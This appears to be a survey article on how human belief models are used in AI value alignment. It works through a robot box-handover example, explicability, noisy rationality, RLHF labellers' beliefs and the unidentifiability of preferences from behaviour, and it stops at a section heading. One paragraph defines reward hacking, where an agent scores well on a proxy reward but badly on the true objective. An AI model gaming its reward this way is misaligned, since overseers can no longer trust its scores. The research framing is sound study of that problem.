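# Human belief models in value alignment: when a policy that scores well under the human's model is acceptable

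## The human's model, the agent's model and the true objective

In AI alignment research, a human belief model is a formal description of what a person believes about an AI agent's goals, its abilities and how the world will respond to its actions. The idea is borrowed from psychology, where "theory of mind" means the ordinary human ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others. Value alignment is the problem of making an agent's pursuit of its specified objective serve what its user really wants. Belief models matter to this problem because people instruct, correct and judge agents based on what they believe about them. *Goal Alignment* (2023) reformulates value alignment around this point, arguing that users' beliefs about a system skew anything they tell it.

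A user's beliefs can be false. An agent may then behave exactly as the user would hope under those beliefs and still do badly, or it may do well but look foolish or dangerous to the user. Researchers who build belief models study how to represent the user's beliefs, how to learn them from what the user says and does, and when a policy that scores well under them is acceptable. Much of this work comes from robotics and automated planning, where the examples are often small enough to check by hand, and it usually describes problems as Markov decision processes.

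### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a situation in which an agent acts step by step and its actions have uncertain results. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the task. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

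To compare policies one adds up the rewards they earn. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The expected return of a policy π is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that chance might do, weighted by its probability. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the discount. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

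In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) describe a robot arm that has to hand a box to a person and can put it down at place A or place B. Place A is closer to the person, but the robot might tip over a nearby water cup. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but if it is full, the spill could give someone an electric shock. The person may not be able to see from where they are whether the cup is full.

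Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box at A is worth 10 to the person and a box at B is worth 8. The person thinks the cup is empty, so they score A at 10 and B at 8. In fact the cup is full, and putting the box at A has a 5% chance of causing a spill, which lowers the score by 200. The true score of A is 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, while B still scores 8. There is only one decision here, so the discount doesn't affect the scores.

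### Three scores for one policy

A policy's expected return depends on the transition function, reward function and discount factor used to calculate it. Three versions matter here. The believed return is calculated in the human's model, using the dynamics and reward that the human believes are in force. The return under the given reward uses the real dynamics and the reward function the designers wrote for the agent. The true return uses the real dynamics and what the human actually wants.

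| Score | Dynamics | Reward | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed return | Human's belief: no spill | As the human understands it | 10 | 8 |
| Return under the given reward, spill priced at 200 | Real: 5% chance of a spill | Written by the designers | 0 | 8 |
| Return under the given reward, spill left out | Real: 5% chance of a spill | Written by the designers | 10 | 8 |
| True return | Real: 5% chance of a spill | What the human wants | 0 | 8 |

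For Hanni and colleagues, the reward in the human's model is the human's belief about the agent's reward function, which may differ from what the human wants. Someone who thinks a delivery robot is rewarded only for saving its battery will expect it to park in the nearest doorway, even though they don't want it to. In the box example, the person assumes that the robot is trying to serve them, so the reward they believe it has matches what they want.

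Authors disagree about whether to trust the given reward. Hanni and colleagues treat the agent's model as the ground truth. It contains the true dynamics, along with an engineered reward and discount factor, and a policy counts as safe if its return in that model is high enough. On this assumption, the return under the given reward equals the true return, and only the human can be mistaken. The assumption is reasonable for a machine whose designers have worked out how much to penalize every accident that matters. The safety test therefore guards only against losses included in the engineered reward.

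In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) question whether the given reward is correct. A user starts with outcomes in mind and writes a reward function that, as far as they can foresee, will lead the agent to those outcomes. If their picture of the agent or the world is wrong, the reward will reflect that error. A user who is sure that the cup is empty has no reason to penalise spills, so a robot that optimises the resulting reward will put the box at A even if its sensors show a full cup. Mechergui and Sreedharan find a similar divide in earlier research. Work on negative side effects mostly takes the reward as correct and adds hard constraints on what the agent may disturb. Methods such as inverse reward design, which infers a designer's real objective from the written reward, treat that reward as partial evidence.

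Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward it was trained on but badly on the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the true objective as something developers never observe. They train instead on a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, and the paper defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given output. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of proxies that people write by hand. Its method keeps the written reward and corrects it with people's preferences.

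Hanni and colleagues assume that the agent's dynamics are correct, as do Mechergui and Sreedharan. This is an idealisation, since a robot with a faulty camera, rather than the human, could be wrong about the cup.

### What the human can be wrong about

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveys how planners make an agent's behaviour understandable. In this survey, the observer's model can include the agent's state, goals, capabilities and reward function, as well as what the observer can see and how well the observer can compute. Errors of computation aside, the human can be wrong about the dynamics, the agent's goal, the agent's ability, or what the agent has already done.

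A mistake about the dynamics is a mistake about what actions lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. False beliefs about facts often appear as mistakes about the dynamics too. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses the psychologists' term "first-order false belief" for an incorrect belief about a fact, such as a disagreement between user and robot over the state of the world. Hanni and colleagues assume that the human and the agent use the same list of states. In such a model, the person's error about the cup appears as a wrong probability of a spill at A, 0 instead of 5%.

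Someone who misjudges the agent's goal may see nothing in its behaviour that reveals the mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue a different goal and still achieve the one the observer has in mind along the way. A robot rewarded for short arm movements will also put the box at A, and the person will take this for helpfulness.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that an approachable appearance can shape what people expect of a robot before it has demonstrated anything. The paper makes an accurate understanding of a robot's capabilities and role one of three conditions for trustworthiness, along with physical safety and behaviour that people can anticipate. When people underestimate a robot's limits, its sensible behaviour looks odd to them. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot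 on a grid whose protruding arm might hit a wall on the direct route. A detour may suit the robot better, but an observer who does not have the arm in mind sees only a longer path. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes the general result that the human cannot agree that the agent's plan is good, even when it is the best decision the agent can make.

An observer who cannot see everything can be mistaken about what the agent has already done. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, model this with a function that maps each action and the resulting state to a signal the observer receives. When two actions produce the same signal, the observer cannot tell which one took place. For example, someone in the next room who hears water running at the sink may conclude that the robot has emptied the cup when it has filled it.

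These mistakes affect different parts of an MDP. A wrong belief about the goal changes the reward function, and a wrong belief about past actions changes the state from which the human starts reasoning. A wrong belief about ability can change the list of available actions, as Mechergui and Sreedharan allow. Hanni and colleagues give both models the same actions, so the human's mistakes about ability can only be about how an action turns out. They also let the human be wrong about the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks.

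### Expecting, requiring and wanting

"Expect" can mean either predict or require. "I expect the robot to use place A" is usually a prediction, while "I expect the robot to keep water off the wiring" is a requirement, and the speaker may well doubt that the robot will meet it. Hanni and colleagues use the predictive sense and assume a rational observer, who expects a policy more strongly the higher they believe its return to be. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the other sense, giving the human a set of requirements that each set a maximum or minimum for how often the agent visits certain states. A maximum of zero means the agent must never enter them.

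A person's preferences are distinct from their expectations. Chakraborti and colleagues contrast an agent that reasons about what a person would *want* it to do with one that reasons about what the person would *expect* it to do. In their example, a household robot does not vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents might not want the noise, or they might not expect anyone to have designed a robot that vacuums at odd hours. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, and Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the distinction may make no difference to the algorithm.

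The value of conforming to a person's expectations depends on whether they want what they expect. A person can predict that a clumsy robot will knock over a chair without wanting it to, and they would be pleased if it left the chair standing. Preferences over actions are also less stable than preferences over outcomes. The person in the box example prefers A to B only because they think the cup is empty, but they still want a box within reach and no accident when they learn the truth. Experiments can also blur the line between expectations and preferences. When researchers ask people to label an agent's behaviour as expected or unexpected, some may report what they would like, and Chakraborti and colleagues consider two earlier studies of explicable planning noticeably open to this problem.

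### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

Chakraborti and colleagues separate three terms for how an agent's behaviour relates to an observer's beliefs, based on what the observer already knows. Behaviour is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the agent's goal expects. It is predictable if it leaves such an observer little doubt about which plan the agent will follow. It is legible if it helps an observer who does not know the goal to work out what it is.

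*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines a plan as explicable if its cost in the human's model is about equal to the cost of the best plan in that model. An explicable plan can still be unpredictable, for instance when several routes look equally good to the observer. Legibility can also conflict with efficiency. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a robot reaching for one of two targets that lie side by side. A straight path is the most efficient, but for most of its length it could lead to either target. A path that curves away early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner.

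In robot motion research, "predictable" often means roughly what planners call "explicable". Pagliarani and colleagues, for example, measure predictability by how probable the whole movement is under a model of human expectations, once the goal is known. They measure legibility as the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal while watching, averaged over the movement with extra weight on the early part.

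None of these definitions limits the true loss. For Sreedharan and colleagues, an explicable plan must be valid in the agent's own model, meaning that it reaches the goal, but it can be worse than the best plan in that model by any amount. Placing the box at A is perfectly explicable and has a true return of 0. Hanni and colleagues add a safety bound, which requires a policy to achieve at least a set share of the best return possible in the agent's model.

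### Four combinations of believed and true return

The box example produces every combination of high and low scores if the cup and the person's belief about it vary independently. Each cell of the table gives the scores for placing the box at A. Placing it at B always scores 8, so "high" means above 8.

| | The cup is empty | The cup is full |
|---|---|---|
| **The human thinks it is empty** | Believed 10, true 10 | Believed 10, true 0 |
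| **The human thinks it is full** | Believed 0, true 10 | Believed 0, true 0 |

When the person's belief is correct, the two scores agree and the person judges A correctly. If the person wrongly thinks the cup is full, a robot that uses A looks reckless to them even though A is the best option. They may step in to stop the robot or trust it less next time, and explaining that the cup is empty would remove their objection. If the person wrongly thinks the cup is empty, they approve of A even though it scores 0 on average. B is then 8 points better than A, but the person thinks it is 2 points worse.

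The human's ranking of A and B is then the reverse of the true ranking. In research on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and its proxy "hackable" if a similar reversal is possible, with the proxy ranking one policy above another that is truly better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this does not settle whether the agent's final policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. Similarly, a person's false belief does not by itself show that the policy they prefer is bad. If the chance of a spill were 0.5%, A would truly score 9, and the person would be wrong about the cup but right about where the box should go. At 1%, A and B would tie at 8, and at 10%, A would score −10.

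Experience will not quickly correct the mistake either. At a 5% risk, 19 in 20 handovers go as the person predicted and earn the full 10 points. If the cup stays full and each handover carries the same independent risk, the chance of 20 handovers in a row without a spill is about 36%.

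## Why a human's expectations are modelled as the output of rational planning

The person in the box example expects the robot to use place A. A researcher who knew the person's beliefs could have worked this out, because A has the higher believed return. Hanni and colleagues rely on this when they assume a rational observer: to find the behaviour someone most expects, they compute the optimal policy in that person's model. They describe the assumption as a common simplification in cognitive science and AI. Spelled out, the argument for it runs as follows:

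1. The human has a model of the agent and its task.
2. The human takes the agent to pursue its goal efficiently.
3. The human can work out, at least roughly, what efficient pursuit looks like in that model.
4. So the policy that the human most expects is the one with the highest believed return.

The argument relies on two assumptions about rationality. The human assumes that the agent is efficient, and the researcher assumes that the human can plan well enough to work out what an efficient agent would do. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right. A spectator at a computer chess match may be certain that the program will find the best move but have no idea which move that is. A parent watching a toddler eat soup doesn't expect the toddler to be efficient, but can predict quite well where the soup will spill.

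The conclusion is also weaker than Hanni and colleagues need, because their rational observer ranks every policy, not just the best one. Someone who thought the agent was perfectly efficient would expect only the best policy and would have no reason to expect the second-best more than the tenth-best.

### Evidence that people expect efficient action

The idea that people understand behaviour by assuming rationality owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can anticipate how it might act as the climate changes, without knowing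 what goes on in its head. The strategy also suits robots, since most users know little about how they work inside. However, its usefulness does not show that people actually follow it, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

Some of the best-known experiments are on infants. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) reviews the experiment that started this line of work, published by Gergely and colleagues in 1995. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small ball jumped over a barrier to reach a larger ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed the small ball either taking the now-open straight path or jumping as before. Infants usually look longer at what is new to them, but these infants looked longer at the familiar jump, as if surprised that the ball still went the long way round. A control group had seen the same jumps with the barrier behind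 the ball, where it blocked nothing, and these infants looked equally long at both paths.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, explain such results by a "principle of rational action", the assumption that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. On their account, one-year-olds relate the action, the goal and the obstacles without thinking about what the ball believes or wants. The same principle later guides their reasoning about mental states. The human's model in explicable planning resembles the earlier form of reasoning, since it does not separately represent what the agent believes.

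Wik pooled 15 papers on infants' expectation that agents act efficiently, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Across 36 experimental conditions, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which he calls small. He also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The 17 control conditions showed no significant effect. Infants seem to stop expecting efficiency from an agent that has already wasted effort. In a 2005 experiment by Kamewari and colleagues, infants of six and a half months expected efficiency from a human and a humanoid robot but not from a moving box. Csibra later found that infants also expected it from a box if the box varied its detours.

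For adults, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. They treat the observer as someone who can plan on the agent's behalf, using an MDP to judge how likely an agent with a given goal would be to act in a given way. On seeing the agent act, the observer reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

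A goal becomes more probable if an agent pursuing it would have been likely to act as this one did. Baker and colleagues therefore call this inference inverse planning.

Baker and colleagues showed participants animated agents moving through simple mazes towards possible goals. Their model penalises the agent by 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. It also penalises standing still by 1, so the agent has a reason to keep moving. In one experiment participants judged the agent's goal as it moved, in another they judged afterwards what it had been aiming for, and in a third they predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared the answers with versions of the model in which the goal stays fixed, can change on the way or includes subgoals, and with a simple heuristic based on the agent's motion. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least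 in scenes this simple, and are flexible about what they count as a goal.

The shortest way through these small mazes was easy to see, however, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can plan on behalf of an agent with a harder task. Baker and colleagues also assumed that the agent saw its whole environment, so its beliefs always matched the world, and they left reasoning about unknown beliefs to later work. Participants could see the whole maze too, so nobody in these experiments had a false belief about the environment, unlike the person who is wrong about the cup.

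### Noisy rationality

Baker and colleagues assume that an agent chooses better actions with higher probability, rather than always choosing the best one. Researchers who model human expectations often apply the same idea to whole policies:

$$P_H(\pi) = \frac{e^{\beta J_H(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{\beta J_H(\pi')}}$$

Here P_H(π) is the probability that the human gives to policy π, J_H(π) is its believed return, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the policies the agent could follow. The rationality parameter β, which is never negative, sets how much differences in return matter. With two policies, only the gap between their returns counts:

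$$P_H(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (J_H(A) - J_H(B))}}$$

In the box example the gap is 10 − 8 = 2. If β is 0.1, the person gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%, which is close to having no expectation. If β is 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 98%. The probability is 50% at β = 0 and approaches 100% as β grows without limit. The meaning of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the person scored the same outcomes out of 100 instead of 10, β would need to be a tenth as large to express the same expectations.

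For any β above 0, a policy with a higher believed return is more expected than one with a lower believed return. This gives the full ranking of policies that Hanni and colleagues assume, which perfect efficiency would not.

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, use noisy rationality in a method that trains an agent to balance its reward against an observer's expectations. They choose it because people have limited computational ability, so someone who cannot work out the best route will sometimes expect a slightly worse one. They acknowledge that the model may describe people imperfectly because of cognitive biases. Under the formula, for example, noise can make the person less sure of A, but at every positive β they still expect A more than B. If they firmly expected B because they thought all robots kept their distance, no choice of β would fit them, and the researcher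 would have to change the believed returns instead.

Gong and Zhang also describe a case in which people seem to rank behaviour by something other than its return. An observer expects a drone to fly straight to its destination and does not know that a strong wind makes this impossible. The drone can fly in a smooth curve, which is the better solution, or in a zigzag that stays closer to the straight line. Gong and Zhang think the observer will find the zigzag more expected because it looks more like a straight flight. Behaviour that resembles the best path often scores close to it, but not always.

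*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) has some direct evidence that observers allow for imperfect behaviour. In one experiment, participants watched part of another agent's route and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. A model of their beliefs that allowed for the ways people depart from optimal behaviour matched their guesses better than one that assumed optimal behaviour.

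It is harder to say whose imperfection β measures. Baker and colleagues attribute the noise to how the agent chooses and carries out its actions, while Gong and Zhang attribute it to the observer's reasoning. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) lets the formula cover both. A person who gives A only 55% may think the robot careless, or may be unable to tell which place is better. A demonstration of the robot's skill could change the person's mind in the first case but would not help in the second.

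### A human who is unsure which model is right

The formula above assumes that the human has settled on one model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, the manager of an office floor watches a robot and thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, but accepts that it may be doing something else. The manager starts with a probability for each model of the robot, judges how likely the observed behaviour is under each model, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

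They also add an "unknown model", which represents the possibility that all of the human's explicit models are wrong. It gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. On this account, behaviour is explicable to the extent that the human can explain it without falling back on the unknown model.

The box example shows what the addition does. Suppose β is 2, and a person who believes the robot can see into the cup watches the robot put the box at B. The table uses invented starting probabilities to compare a person who had considered that the cup might be full with one who had not.

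| Hypothesis | Considered a full cup: before | After seeing B | Never considered it: before | After seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is empty | 90% | 18% | 95% | 41% |
| The cup is full | 5% | 55% | – | – |
| Unknown model | 5% | 27% | 5% | 59% |

A person who had given a full cup even a 5% chance now thinks it the most likely explanation, so the robot's choice has corrected their belief, but a person who had never considered it mostly concludes that they do not understand the robot. Earlier work on legible behaviour left out the unknown model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that, without it, a robot could signal its goal by an absurdly roundabout route, as long as that route was even less likely under any other goal. When the unknown model is included, someone who sees such a route starts to doubt that they understand the robot.

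Uncertainty also complicates the link between expectation and believed return. Suppose, leaving out the unknown model for simplicity, that the person thinks there is a 60% chance the cup is empty and is sure the robot can see whether it is. Averaged over the two possibilities, A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and B scores 8. Yet with β = 2, the person gives A a probability of about 59%, because they expect the robot to use A whenever it sees an empty cup. Expectation matches believed return again if the person's model includes what the robot can see. The policy "A if the cup is empty, B if it is full" scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, more than either fixed choice, and it is the policy the person expects. A researcher who leaves the robot's eyesight out of the human's model will predict the wrong expectation, even with the right probabilities for the cup.

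### People who misjudge the agent's ability

The rational-observer argument holds if the human only misjudges the agent's grip or speed, because the human still expects whatever policy is best under the dynamics they believe in. The argument is weaker if they doubt that the agent will find the best policy or stick to it.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies how such doubts affect feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Existing methods usually model these judgements as depending on the person's reward function, or on how well things would turn out if the agent acted optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues model them as depending on what the person believes the agent can do. For instance, a labeller who sees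 a robot step onto a narrow ledge might approve or disapprove depending on whether they think it will get across or fall.

To test this, Dandekar and colleagues primed participants to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities. The groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one picks a person at random from each group, the chance that the first scores higher is 31 percentage points greater than the chance that the second does. The effect is moderate and the sample is small. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed 46 per group, about a third of the recruits in total. The study also measured preferences rather than predictions. Still, it shows that a simple intervention can shift people's beliefs about an agent's ability, and that people who don't assume an optimal agent give different feedback.

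Dandekar and colleagues also asked what labellers ought to believe. They proved a bound of δ/(1 − γ) on the loss of the agent's final policy, where δ measures the mismatch between the labeller's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs, and γ is the discount factor. This equals the total discounted loss from losing δ at every step of an endless run. The bound is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99, so it is much weaker for an agent that looks far ahead. In synthetic experiments, which included gridworlds, they found that labellers often did better when they did not assume an optimal agent. The ledge example suggests a reason, since praising the robot for stepping onto the ledge teaches it the wrong lesson if it will never learn to cross safely.

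Outside the laboratory, people err in both directions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes people who overestimate how well an AI system's scale translates into performance from people who underestimate it. As an example of overestimation, it cites Marcoccia and colleagues (2026), who found that unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate while leaving them twice as confident. The evidence for underestimation includes an experiment in which 70.83% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions, but only 50.7% did so for more serious ones. A single fixed estimate of competence cannot explain that drop, because an agent's ability does not depend on the stakes.

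*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a rival account, in which people predict an AI system's decisions by projecting their own beliefs onto it rather than by planning on its behalf, and then adjust when they see an explanation. Both accounts give the same answer in the box example, because the person would choose A themselves. They would differ for the robot with the protruding arm. An observer who plans with the arm in mind will expect a detour, while one who only projects will expect the route they would walk themselves.

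### Generalising about language models

Large language models answer some questions well and others badly, in ways that people find hard to predict. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

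For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could predict which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change more minds than right ones, at an average probability of 0.46 against 0.32. People reasoned as would be sensible with a human student: if a model failed a basic question about colour, they doubted that it could do chemistry, but a correct answer did little to change their expectations.

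It worked less well for the language models of the time. Llama-2 70B, for example, tracked which positions the players in a football match had swapped into, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations, which were predicted using BERT. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a cautious user who needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392. The 0.013 gap is small, and the participants had seen only one answer each time. But the reversal is consistent with the idea that people can come to trust a stronger model on questions it still gets wrong.

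Those models are now old, and later ones may have other gaps, but people may keep expecting an AI's abilities to go together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and that they overestimated its performance relative to their own. The rational-observer argument can accommodate such people by including their mistaken beliefs about the agent in their model, but it doesn't help find out what those beliefs are.

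### How far a correct reading of the agent reaches

An observer with a correct picture of an agent may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that chooses whatever maximises its expected utility under its own model of the world. They call it "grounded" if it correctly predicts the effects of all its decisions in the environment where it was trained. An outside observer who knows the agent's utility and sees everything that happens in that environment then tries to predict what the agent will do when something changes.

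Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Treatment 1 gives a good outcome in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have it at a particular level. Doctors want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree exactly on all the training data. In one, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

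The difficulty is that patients who have this blood pressure naturally may differ from the others in ways nobody has recorded. Their results do not reveal how the other patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. For an outcome that is either good or bad, and with no further information about the patient, the condition that Bellot and colleagues prove simplifies to

$$P_d(z, \text{good}) + P_{d^*}(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

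where z is the situation that the change imposes and P_d is the probability, in training, under decision d. The observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some alternative d satisfies this inequality. Neither term can exceed the share of training cases in which z occurred. In the medical example that share is 40% under both treatments, so the sum can never pass 0.8, and no set of results would have been enough. The observer needs z to have been the case more than half the time.

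Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows part of the world has changed, but nobody can specify how, an observer cannot use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any decision. The observer can predict more after watching an agent that is grounded in several environments. Predictions get worse if the agent pursues a proxy for the utility the observer has in mind, and an observer who knows nothing about how the two are related again cannot rule out any decision.

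These are limits on what an observer can be certain of, and real agents may be more regular than the worst case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single belief, inferred from a language model's choices, predicts what the model does elsewhere. Weaker models' actions followed the inferred belief only loosely. Stronger models came closer to a fixed rule of acting whenever the belief passed a threshold, much as a noisily rational agent would with a higher β. Predictions for the stronger models also generalised better to held-out instructions and subject areas.

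Bellot and colleagues' theorems don't contradict the rational-observer argument as an account of what people expect, since people form expectations whether or not the evidence supports them. But the theorems do undermine the inference from "the human expects this" to "the agent will probably do this". An observer who makes a confident prediction in an unfamiliar situation must rely partly on a guess about how the agent sees the world.

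### A default to be checked

How accurate the assumption must be depends on its use. To choose between two policies, the planner of Hanni and colleagues needs only a ranking of which one the human expects more, so β can be badly wrong without affecting the choice. A designer who wants to know whether a user will be startled also needs the probability. Both uses require a correct model of the returns the human believes each policy would earn. The evidence that people reason this way is strongest where the efficient path is obvious, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues call for more user studies of their framework. For a complex machine, it is better to treat rational planning as a default to check against the people concerned than as a description of how they form expectations.

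The check should ask about behaviour, because people can more easily say what they think a robot will do next than what they believe about the nature of an AI system. Gong and Zhang's method, for example, asks people which of two behaviours they find more expected. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) points out that people find it hard to report their beliefs about an AI system's nature accurately. It also found that presenting a language model as a companion affects which mental capacities people attribute to it.

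Suppose the person in the box example says there is a 70% chance that the robot will use A. With a gap of 2 between the believed returns, the formula gives β ≈ 0.42. If B is then moved further away, so that a box there is worth 5 to the person instead of 8, the gap grows to 5 and the same β gives a probability of about 89% for A. If the person still says 70%, their expectation does not depend on the difference in value, and the researcher needs another model of this person before letting a robot use it to plan.

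## Whether a person's beliefs can be told apart from what they want

A researcher needs to know what a particular person believes in order to model them, and also what they want in order to build an agent that serves them. The researcher usually has to infer both from the same evidence, which is the person's choices and feedback.

Suppose someone can walk to a shop by two routes. The shortcut takes 4 minutes and runs along the top of a steep bank, and the detour takes 10. The ground by the bank is firm enough that nobody will slip, yet the person always takes the detour. They may dislike the shortcut or wrongly think it dangerous, and they would take the detour in either case. The difference matters to a robot guide that knows the ground is firm and has to choose a route for them. The table lists five explanations, with invented scores for each route as the person sees it.

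| What the person wants | What they believe and how they choose | Shortcut | Detour | Best route for the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To arrive soon (−1 a minute) and not to fall (−100) | 10% chance of a fall; takes the better route | −14 | −10 | Shortcut |
| To arrive soon (−1 a minute) and to avoid the edge (−8) | No chance of a fall; takes the better route | −12 | −10 | Detour |
| A long walk (+1 a minute) | No chance of a fall; takes the better route | 4 | 10 | Detour |
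| To arrive soon (−1 a minute) | No chance of a fall; takes the worse route | −4 | −10 | Shortcut |
| Nothing in particular (0) | Takes the detour out of habit | 0 | 0 | Either |

Different beliefs and wants can also produce the same score within a single row. In the first row, the risk of a fall lowers the shortcut's score by 10% × 100 = 10. Someone who put the chance of a fall at 50%, but minded falling only a fifth as much, would also score the shortcut at −14. The choice between the routes depends on the product of the two numbers, so neither number can be worked out from the choice.

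### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether IRL can work when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that comes between wanting and acting, including biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

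Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function can explain every policy. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward is, like the habitual walker in the last row. More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Acting cautiously cannot protect an agent either. They cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

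Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this does not solve the problem:

1. Take the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward that together explain the behaviour. A few extra lines make it output the behaviour itself.
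2. A few more lines turn the behaviour into a trivial explanation. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
3. The trivial explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

A similar method yields the opposite of the person's true rewards. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back before choosing. The new rewards and planner together predict the same behaviour as the originals and are about as simple. The third and fourth rows of the table show this with one person who enjoys a long walk and chooses well, and another who wants a short walk and chooses badly.

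These results assume a programming language in which the extra steps are short. Someone could rig a language so that the true explanation was the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the trivial ones. They argue that it has to specify the exact size of each of a person's biases, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, and that result alone is a serious problem for a learner that relies on simplicity.

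### Assumptions, other tasks and direct questions

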